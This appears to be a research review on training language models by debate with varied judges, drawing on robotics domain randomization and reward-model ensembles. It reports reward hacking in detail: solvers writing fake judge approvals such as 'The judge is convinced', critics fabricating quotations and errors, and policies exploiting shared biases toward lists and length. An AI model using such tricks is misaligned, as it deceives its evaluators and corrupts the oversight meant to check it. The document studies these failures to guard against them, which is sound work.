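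The questions changed during training but the judge did not, so a trick that worked on the judge once could work on any question. This is a good argument for varying the judge. For the same reason, a high reward on new questions doesn't show that the debaters learned to argue honestly.

### Tricks without an opponent

The RLAIF solver learned to write solutions containing comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, although this condition had no critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed.

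In one of the problems, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The solver answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are still in the pile. It assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be finished already, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all the choices gives 704.

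The solution then included approving remarks written as if by the judge and an imaginary critic, such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win." The real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver may have been supplying text that looked like an evaluation, leaving the judge little to add, though the researchers did not test this.

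Two attempts to fix RLAIF without a critic made it worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver hacked the judge faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell quickly.

### What the critic stopped, and what it learned

Late in debate training, the solver no longer showed the same hacking behaviours, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which behaviours debate prevents, or why. One plausible reason is that remarks the solver invents for a critic are less convincing when a real critic is about to speak.

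The critic could also point out mistakes hidden in plausible solutions. In one debate, the solver had to minimise a product of two sums that added to 8. It derived a lower bound for one of the sums and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that it couldn't, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the solver.

The critic earned reward for making the solver lose, even when the solver was right. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, yet it learned the same behaviour as critics told to attack. For example, it would complain that a problem didn't say whether numbers were real or complex.

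Such complaints rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won a vote or two. When votes are averaged, one vote in eight gives the critic a reward of 0.125, while conceding to a correct solution usually gives it nothing. Under majority voting, that single vote would also have given it nothing. So averaging has a drawback here, even though majority voting gives extra reward to tricks that sway most votes.

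In a separate test, the researchers fixed the solver and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly. The critic learned to do this reasonably well, so its difficulty was not simply an inability to recognise errors. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too noisy or changed its initial assessment too rarely.

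### Word limits and their cost

Limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words stopped critics from winning by length alone. The limits did not apply to solutions. Accuracy and training dynamics were similar across the three limits. At 150 words, critics began to use bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy did not fall.

The lack of room to explain is a particular problem because the judge has to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. A solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step, so pointing out the step may not show whether the answer is right. The judge may have to derive the answer itself, with little help from the critic.

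Word limits also work only against a bias that the designer has already noticed. The designer could easily see that critiques were growing longer. A judge's preference for certain technical vocabulary would be harder to spot and harder to write a limit for.

The researchers tried other ways to balance the game in early runs. Allowing draws, or using a fixed critic that didn't learn alongside the solver, did no better than RLAIF and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to train too, though the evidence is mixed. They cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of several samples and found that a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic added little.

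### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues tested debate with a weaker judge by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. This judge could barely solve the problems alone. Without a critic, the solver hacked it very quickly, for instance by writing "The judge is convinced" in its solutions.

Debate with one critique did better, but the critic behaved worse than with the stronger judge. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed, often in capitals, that the solver had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed.

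Letting the solver rebut the critique kept the judge's verdicts closest to the truth, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were unimpressive, as the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In early runs with the stronger judge, adding a rebuttal had shown no advantage.

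In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found no benefit from rebuttals in code and logic tasks. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they didn't train the debaters. Rebuttals may add little until training has taught the critic to bluff, which would make the two results compatible.

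Training with the weakened judge also failed to correct some misleading behavior. When the researchers prompted the critic to mislead the judge, it fabricated arithmetic errors, and it kept doing so throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. But a solver prompted to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions were easier to defend. The solver's accuracy improved about as much against the misleading critic as against an ordinary one.

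### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to write harsh, unfounded critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

These results are less contradictory than they sound, because accuracy can rise even while the critic hacks the judge. Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge's verdict on any one solution is now very unreliable. But correct solutions still earn 0.20 on average and wrong ones 0.05, an advantage of 1 − p − q = 0.15, so training continues to favour correct solutions. Accuracy can keep rising until the judge rejects nearly everything and the advantage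 is too small to detect through the noise.

Several differences could explain why the hacking was worse. Wells and colleagues used an easier dataset, MATH, on which their starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, already did very well. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. They also updated fewer of the model's weights than Kenton and colleagues, who trained all of them. Their weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was a small model susceptible to emotive language. The same behaviour appeared more slowly when the judge was a copy of the starting model.

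The order of turns may matter as well. In the format with the most severe hacking, the critic spoke last, after the solver had replied to the critique. Some critics learned to approve a solution at first and condemn it in their final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. In the debates with a rebuttal before a weakened Gemini judge, the solver spoke last and the judge's verdicts became more reliable. An extra turn might therefore help or hurt depending on who gets it. The experiments differed in too many other ways for us to be confident about this, and the published results from Wells and colleagues show only one random seed for each setting.

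### An earlier experiment with assigned answers

Debate training had shown some promise two years earlier, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael. The debaters could read a short story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the story, and the other a tempting wrong one. Each side spoke twice, and neither could see the other's speech from the same round.

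The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before debate training, the judge agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time, although lone debaters were right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates, which made it more accurate and better calibrated. They then generated pairs of alternative speeches, estimated how confident the judge would be after each, and trained the debaters to prefer the better one. This is a form of direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons collected in advance instead of scoring new outputs during training.

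Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved. Training a lone debater to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. After training, the debaters also used 96% more quoted words, while lone debaters seemed to quote less and repeated themselves.

However, letting the debaters refute each other added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debates, and 75% when it read speeches for both sides by debaters who had never seen each other's arguments. It was just as accurate after one round of debate as after two. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers, which makes this a weaker test of debate than the mathematics experiments, where the critic had to find a mistake.

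The debaters succeeded with an untrained GPT-4o judge, which is the most relevant result for varied judges. Their win rates with this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for debaters who argued without an opponent. Having an opponent may therefore already discourage many tricks that work on only one judge. But both judges were OpenAI models and may have shared preferences, and the training was much lighter than the reinforcement learning that later produced judge hacking.

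### What varied judges could add

An opponent looks most useful against wrong solutions that any judge would find plausible, such as those that fooled several model families in Zhou's experiment. These solutions were tidy and grew shorter on average, but they contained faulty arithmetic, which an opponent could point out for any judge to check.

Varied judges look more useful against the critic's own tricks, at least where judges differ in how susceptible they are. A judge that checks quotations against the solution will not accept an invented one, and another judge may penalise capitals and bold text. Varied judges look less useful against verbosity, because so many judges favour long answers that a designer would probably still need a word limit.

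Varied judges wouldn't teach critics to concede. An honest critic facing a correct solution gets almost no reward, so it risks little by trying a trick. Suppose two judges in ten accept any critique written in capitals and the other eight always rule correctly. The critic will use capitals against correct solutions, because that raises its average reward from 0 to 0.2.

The solver would benefit, because correct solutions would still earn it 0.8 in this example and wrong ones nothing, so it would keep learning to produce correct ones. If the designer had used a single judge and happened to pick one of the two gullible ones, correct solutions would also earn nothing, and training would not favor them.

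## Domain randomization in robotics

The closest precedent for training against many judges comes from robotics. Training in simulation costs less and is safer than training on a real robot, but every simulator gets some of the physics wrong. A policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, can learn movements that work only because of those errors. Domain randomization randomly changes the simulator throughout training, so exploiting any one error rarely works. With enough variety, the real world should be like one more variation of the simulator.

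The objective is an average, as it is with a judge population. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, writes it as

maximise the average of J(π; ξ) over ξ drawn from p,

where ξ is the simulator's settings, p is the distribution they come from, and J is the expected reward of policy π under those settings. If ξ is a judge and J is the debater's chance of winning, this is the mean m from the five-judge examples.

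### Random textures and random physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on robot vision by training a network only on crude computer-generated pictures to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. In each picture they randomized the lights, the camera's position and angle, the texture of every surface, and the number of other objects on the table. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checkerboards, so the pictures did not look like photographs. Only the target's size and shape stayed the same.

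On 480 webcam images, the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene. Leaving other objects out of the training pictures raised the average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

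In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target in a simulation with varied physics. They randomized 95 quantities, including masses, friction and the delay between actions. A policy trained without randomization failed all ten attempts on the real robot. The best policy trained with randomization succeeded 89% of the time.

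Leaving out one kind of variation could undo most of this. Real-world success fell to 29% when the researchers fixed the delay between actions, and to 25% when they left out sensor noise. Fixing the masses of the robot's parts reduced it only to 64%. These figures are rough, with 12 to 28 attempts behind each, but they suggest that which properties vary matters more than how many do. Similarly, fifty personas of one model might protect debaters less than two judges that differ in the right way.

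### Widening the range automatically

Choosing the randomization ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated this choice for a five-fingered hand at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training starts in a single simulator that matches measurements of the real robot. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range at that edge if the policy does well enough and narrows it if the policy does badly.

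The table shows how many times in a row the hand could turn a block to a requested orientation, up to a limit of 50.

| Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic widening, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic widening, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The comparison somewhat favors the automatic method, because the researchers had not retuned the manual ranges after changing the hardware. But the two policies with equal training time performed about equally well in simulation, and the difference between them became clear only on the real hand. Simulation results were even more misleading for the vision system, whose error in judging the cube's orientation without randomization was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality.

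The Rubik's cube was harder. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. After months of training, the best policy completed half of a difficult scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. Policies trained for two weeks never got halfway, whether their randomization ranges were set manually or automatically.

A debate trainer could copy this by starting with one judge and adding others as the debaters improve, but improvement is harder to measure in debate. The robot's score measures success at the task, but when a model debates itself, the two sides' win rates always add up to one, whether or not the model has improved. It would be better to add judges once the correct side wins often enough, though the trainer can measure this only on questions with known answers.

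### Current use

Randomization is now standard in training humanoid robots to walk and control their whole bodies, according to *FADA* (2026). *Push the Limit* (2026), for example, trained a full-scale humanoid to sprint in simulation, randomly changing its mass by up to 5 kg and shoving it every 5 to 10 seconds.

Roboticists rarely rely on randomization alone. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes two complements, which are making the simulator more accurate and letting the policy adapt once it is on the robot. In one early case, a four-legged robot walked only after researchers had improved their model of its motors and randomized what remained uncertain. Researchers still choose randomization ranges largely empirically, although language models can now write ranges that match human designs. He and Xu also graded one claim from each of 185 papers on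 transfer in robot learning and found no independent replications, so precise numbers in this field deserve some caution.

The choice of what to vary still matters with newer models. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that varying camera position and table height helped robot arms more than varying lighting or backgrounds, and that varying everything together worked best.

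*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to language models that use software tools, with noisy text in place of sensor noise and temporary software errors in place of faulty motors. It varies the task conditions but not the judge that decides whether the model succeeded.

### When the range covers the real case

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which the method should succeed. They assume that one of M simulators matches reality, though nobody knows which, and that training finds the policy with the best average reward across all M. They bound the gap between that policy's real-world reward and the best achievable one.

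Suppose some policy falls at most C short of the best possible reward in each of M simulators, one of which matches reality. The policy with the highest average reward then falls short by at most C on average, so its shortfalls add up to at most M × C. At worst, the entire shortfall occurs in the simulator that matches reality. If C is 0.02 and there are five simulators, the real gap is at most 0.1. With fifty simulators, the bound rises to 1, which is trivial if rewards range from 0 to 1.

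With infinitely many simulators, the guarantee divides C by the probability of drawing one close to reality and adds a small term for the remaining difference. It therefore weakens as realistic simulators become rarer in training. Chen and colleagues also show that the method can fail badly if the probability of drawing a realistic simulator is zero.

They remark that the results extend easily to rewards that vary between simulators, so the theory could in principle apply to judges if we hold the opponent fixed. But one of the judges would have to rule almost exactly as the truth requires, and some way of arguing would have to do nearly as well as possible with every judge, which gullible judges make difficult. In the earlier example of five judges with a quirk each, honest argument scores 0.3 less with each judge than the trick that exploits that judge's quirk. These gaps add up to 1.5,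 which is more than the maximum reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that honest argument has the best average, although it does in that example.

In practice, the method may not need exact coverage. Real tables don't have random checkerboard patterns, yet Tobin and colleagues' detectors worked, presumably because shape was a reliable clue both in every training picture and in reality. The hope is that truth will be a similarly reliable clue in debate, which requires that most judges reward true arguments at least a little and that no trick is rewarded as consistently.

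Designers can also use real data to choose which simulator settings to cover. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, fit the distribution of simulators to recordings from the real system instead of sampling evenly across broad ranges. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the fitted distribution converges to the true settings as the data grow. One could similarly weight judges so that together they reproduce a set of careful human verdicts. This would bring the population closer to those humans, including any consistent mistakes they make.

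### The cost of too much variety

A wider randomization range is more likely to include the real robot's conditions, but it can also make the policy worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained across very different conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, making it cautious even on a normal robot. Unrealistic combinations of settings can also teach it to ignore things that matter. The text recommends measuring the robot as accurately as practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain.

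Too much variety can also slow learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed randomization ranges, those trained on the widest ranges took longest to learn. Policies learned much faster when the ranges widened gradually than with any of the fixed ranges.

Cautious debaters would probably stick to points that even the weakest judge can follow. That might be acceptable for a simple arithmetic error, but it would discourage a critic from explaining a subtle one. Implausible judges could do more harm, because debaters may learn to leave out good evidence if a designer adds several judges that distrust every citation.

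He and Xu argue that training for the worst simulators instead of the average produces caution, which is useful when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily. Training for the worst-case judge has a further problem, because it can give the two debaters a common interest.

### Policies that recognise their environment

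A policy with memory can avoid some of this caution by working out which conditions it faces and adapting. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the policy with memory succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 67% for one that saw only the current state.

In *RMA* (2021), a separate network estimates the conditions from the robot's recent states and actions. Akkaya and colleagues' policy learned to do something similar without explicit training to do so. Over a trial, it became about 1.6 seconds faster at flipping the cube, and it slowed down again when they erased its memory. A simple classifier could also predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

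More recent policies adapt to much larger differences. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on randomly generated robots with legs or wheels, and gave it a memory long enough to span several attempts. In simulated tests on ten robots it had never seen, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, while a policy with an older type of memory scored 0.37 after the same training. LocoFormer could also use a fall in one attempt to do better in the next.

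Chen and colleagues' theory also depends on memory. Over H steps, the total loss of a policy with memory grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. Without memory, the total can grow in proportion to H. A debate has only a few turns, and if the judge stays silent until the end, the debater has little to learn from before then.

A robot that adapts to its environment does no harm, because its goal stays the same. For example, a puck has to reach the target whatever the friction. Adapting is harmful in a debater that recognises its judge, because what counts as success changes with the judge.

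### How far the analogy holds

The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Robotics | Debate training |
|---|---|
| A simulator | A judge |
| Masses, friction, delays, textures | Model, prompt, persona, injected bias |
| A movement that works only in one simulator | An argument that exploits a judge quirk |
| An error common to every simulator | A shared flaw |
| The real world | A trusted human's verdict or the correct answer |

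The comparison is weakest when all the simulators, or all the judges, err in the same direction. Akkaya and colleagues varied gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, around a true value of 9.8, so a policy that relied on weak gravity would do worse when gravity was strong. But if every simulator had too much friction, a loose grip would work in all of them and the real hand would drop the cube. Judges may share errors in this way, since models often make the same mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), deceptive outputs learned against one judge also scored well on other judge-based benchmarks.

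Suppose padding an argument raises a debater's chance of winning by between 0 and 0.2, depending on the judge. If the judges are spread evenly across that range, padding still gains about 0.1 on average, even though the range includes an unbiased judge. To cancel that gain, the designer would have to add judges that penalize padding about as strongly. The designer can create such judges by injecting biases, but only for a bias that the designer has noticed and can measure.

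Judges' unknown weaknesses are therefore a bigger problem. A simulator comes with a list of physical parameters, but even that list is incomplete. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot with standard randomization, which did not include springy joints or soft ground. The policies walked well on a laboratory floor. When the researchers added springiness to the joints in simulation, none of the three training runs produced a policy that could walk forward, and the robot fell every time on a real gym mat.

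To fix this, they disturbed the joints with small neural networks whose weights they drew at random for each episode. The disturbances did not have to match any named parameter, and the resulting policies crossed the mat in every run. A trainer could perhaps disturb a judge's internal computations similarly to produce errors that nobody has thought to list. But random disturbances would probably produce judges whose preferences vary around the original judge's, so any strong bias towards confident arguments might survive in most of them.

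Roboticists also find out quickly when their randomization has missed something, because the robot falls over, but there is no such visible sign when a debate judge accepts a bad argument. Trainers can check verdicts on questions with known answers, but debaters may behave differently on the questions debate is meant for, where the answers are unknown.

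## Reward-model ensembles

Reward models resemble debate judges more closely than simulators do, because they score text and a language model trained on their scores can learn to exploit their mistakes. Researchers have trained language models against several reward models at once, which is close to the many-judges proposal without the debate. This usually reduced exploitation, but did little to prevent models from exploiting mistakes that most of the reward models made.

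### Proxy reward and gold reward

A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer they prefer, and train the reward model to predict these choices. Under the usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

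where r is the score. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then use the scores as the reward for training another language model, the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised hard for a reward model's score. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised the policy against a proxy's score (the proxy reward) and used the gold model's score (the gold reward) to check whether the answers had really improved.

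Both rewards rose at first, but then the gold reward peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a solver without a critic.

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues tracked the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the initial one, which is zero at the start and grows as the outputs change. Let d be its square root. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, and the gold reward closely followed

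d(α − βd).

With reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly overoptimization reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward in best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Drawing more samples makes the chosen answer worse on average. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

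Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If so, doubling the amount of useful optimisation requires squaring the number of comparisons, such as from a thousand to a million, so more data alone looks like a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise.

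Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward comes from ordinary noise. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing lucky ones. With normally distributed scores, the real share of the apparent gain is

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When the gold reward and the proxy's noise have equal variance, half the gain in proxy reward is a real gain in gold reward. Averaging five proxies with independent noise would raise that share to 83%. Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but it can't make the gold reward fall.

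Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Averaging several proxies fixes this only if they extrapolate differently. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can actively manipulate a reward model. Their own models were too weak to do this.

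### Mean, worst case and variance penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a similar setup but replaced the single proxy with an ensemble, usually of five. The members started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons and settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the training data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score.

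They tried three ways of combining the scores R_1 to R_k. Mean optimization uses the average, R̄. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, min(R_1, …, R_k). Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple λ of the variance:

R̄ − λ × [(R_1 − R̄)² + … + (R_k − R̄)²] / k.

These are the same rules as the mean, minimum and variance penalty for judges, except that with only one policy there is no constant sum to preserve.

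The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. People often disagree about which answer is better, so in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean showed some when labels were flipped.

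Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. When Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that performance suffered.

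Disagreement between the ensemble's members helps explain the difference. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy drifted towards answers the members disagreed on, presumably because some members overrated them. Gains from a larger ensemble levelled off quickly, and four members usually did about as well as five.

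### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Ensemble members that share a pretrained model may also share its misconceptions. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model into five reward models, giving 25 per task and size. They used these to build two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a pretrain ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while members of a fine-tune ensemble shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

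The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimising against the models revealed their differences. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time, both for these summaries and for a helpful assistant's replies. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model also rated its choices more highly than models from other runs did, so they were worse at detecting its mistakes.

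This carried over to the ensembles. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the chosen summaries beat the initial policy's as follows.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

Scores from a larger reward model used for evaluation fell most often after reinforcement learning with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tune ensembles, and rarely with pretrain ensembles.

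In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the aggregation rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model's scores for a prompt can all shift by the same constant without affecting the fit. If one member's scores all run ten points low, that member always sets the minimum. To correct for this, the researchers added a training term that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Debate judges that report win probabilities share a scale, but a judge that gives unusually low probabilities could still set the minimum most of the time.

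### Hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific habits that the policy had picked up in reinforcement learning, and found five that even the pretrain ensembles didn't prevent. Fine-tune ensembles are less varied, so they would presumably have done no better.

The assistant learned to answer in lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone. This looks like averaged exploitation, since high scores for lists from some members were enough to raise the ensemble's average.

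Reddit summaries became about twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences. In a third task, where the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Vague summaries contain less that could be wrong, and every member of the ensemble rewarded them.

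Ensemble members tend to disagree on answers near the boundary between good and bad, but they disagree too little on answers far from their training data. Training can push a policy towards those unfamiliar answers, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If they do, a variance penalty won't discourage the policy from giving those answers.

### Why the two experiments disagree

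In both experiments, ensembles beat single reward models, but the amount of overoptimization that remained differed. The most likely reasons are differences in the labels and in how the researchers checked the results.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training labels | A gold reward model, with some labels flipped at random | Human annotators |
| How members differed | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed |
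| Check on the results | The same gold reward model | A larger reward model, a separately prompted model, and counts of specific habits |
| Overoptimization that remained | None with the minimum or variance penalty, plus a small KL penalty in PPO | Less than with single models, but five hacks survived |

Flipping labels adds random errors, but human errors are often systematic. For example, tired annotators may favour long or polite answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

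A synthetic gold model also fails to detect some kinds of reward hacking. If it rewards lists as much as the proxies do, a policy that writes everything as a list will appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models might make the synthetic results misleading.

Eisenstein and colleagues checked for reward hacking with two evaluators, a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen those data. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the reward model did. A held-out debate judge could be similarly lenient if it comes from the same model family as the training judges.

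The amount of training may also matter. Coste and colleagues recorded rewards throughout a single run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues' more pessimistic result seems the better guide to debate, where model judges make systematic errors and no gold judge is available. But it shows only that the variance penalty fails when the ensemble's members agree.

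### The limit of a large ensemble

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. They consider a policy that maximises its expected reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the initial model. For a reward r, the exact solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

initial probability of y × exp(r(y) / τ).

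Suppose r is the mean of n reward models drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and r̄ is the average score over the whole distribution. As n grows, the expected gold reward of the policy that is optimal for r approaches that of the policy that is optimal for r̄, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the members are unbiased, r̄ equals the gold reward, so this limit is the best achievable result. If they share a bias, the limit is the expected gold reward of the policy that is optimal for the biased mean.

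If the members overrate lists by 0.2 on average and τ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list against an equally good prose answer by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, however many members the ensemble has. This holds whether all members overrate lists by 0.2, or half overrate them by 0.4 and the rest not at all. In the limit only the average bias matters, so a large population doesn't stop the policy from exploiting that bias, whether or not every member shares it.

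The theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the members are independent draws from one distribution, and that training finds the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found in experiments that PPO and two other common training methods stayed well below the theoretical limit, while best-of-n came close to it. They did not test ensembles, because they regarded reward hacking and ensembling as well established. The theorem also covers only the mean, and only a policy without an opponent.

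The 1/√n rate alone doesn't determine how many members are enough. Quadrupling the ensemble halves the error bound, but the bound includes a constant that can be very large when the KL penalty is weak. For scores between −1 and 1, the constant's worst-case value is almost five billion when the penalty weight τ is 0.1 and about 7.4 when τ is 1.

The distribution that ensemble members are drawn from can explain why varying the pretraining seed helped more. A fine-tune ensemble draws its members from the reward models that one pretrained model can produce, so adding members leaves that model's peculiarities in r̄. A pretrain ensemble averages over those peculiarities too. Both ensembles keep any peculiarities that come from the preference data or the shared architecture, which probably produced the surviving hacks.

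### Merged and retrained reward models

Running several reward models takes memory and compute, so some researchers merge them into one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. This would normally ruin a neural network, but the weights of models that share their pretraining tend to stay close enough for averaging to work. In comparisons scored by a separate preference model, a policy trained with a merged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. When ten reward models were merged instead of two, the policy's performance peaked higher and collapsed later in training.

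Ramé and colleagues argue that merging also handles wrong labels better than averaging scores does. Each fine-tuning run memorises the wrong labels in its own way, and averaging the weights mostly keeps what the runs have in common. This helps with random label errors but not with a bias the runs share. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a merged model in a setting where the reward models all preferred biased responses. Under PPO, the share of biased responses rose to 100%, faster than with two other reward models designed to resist hacking.

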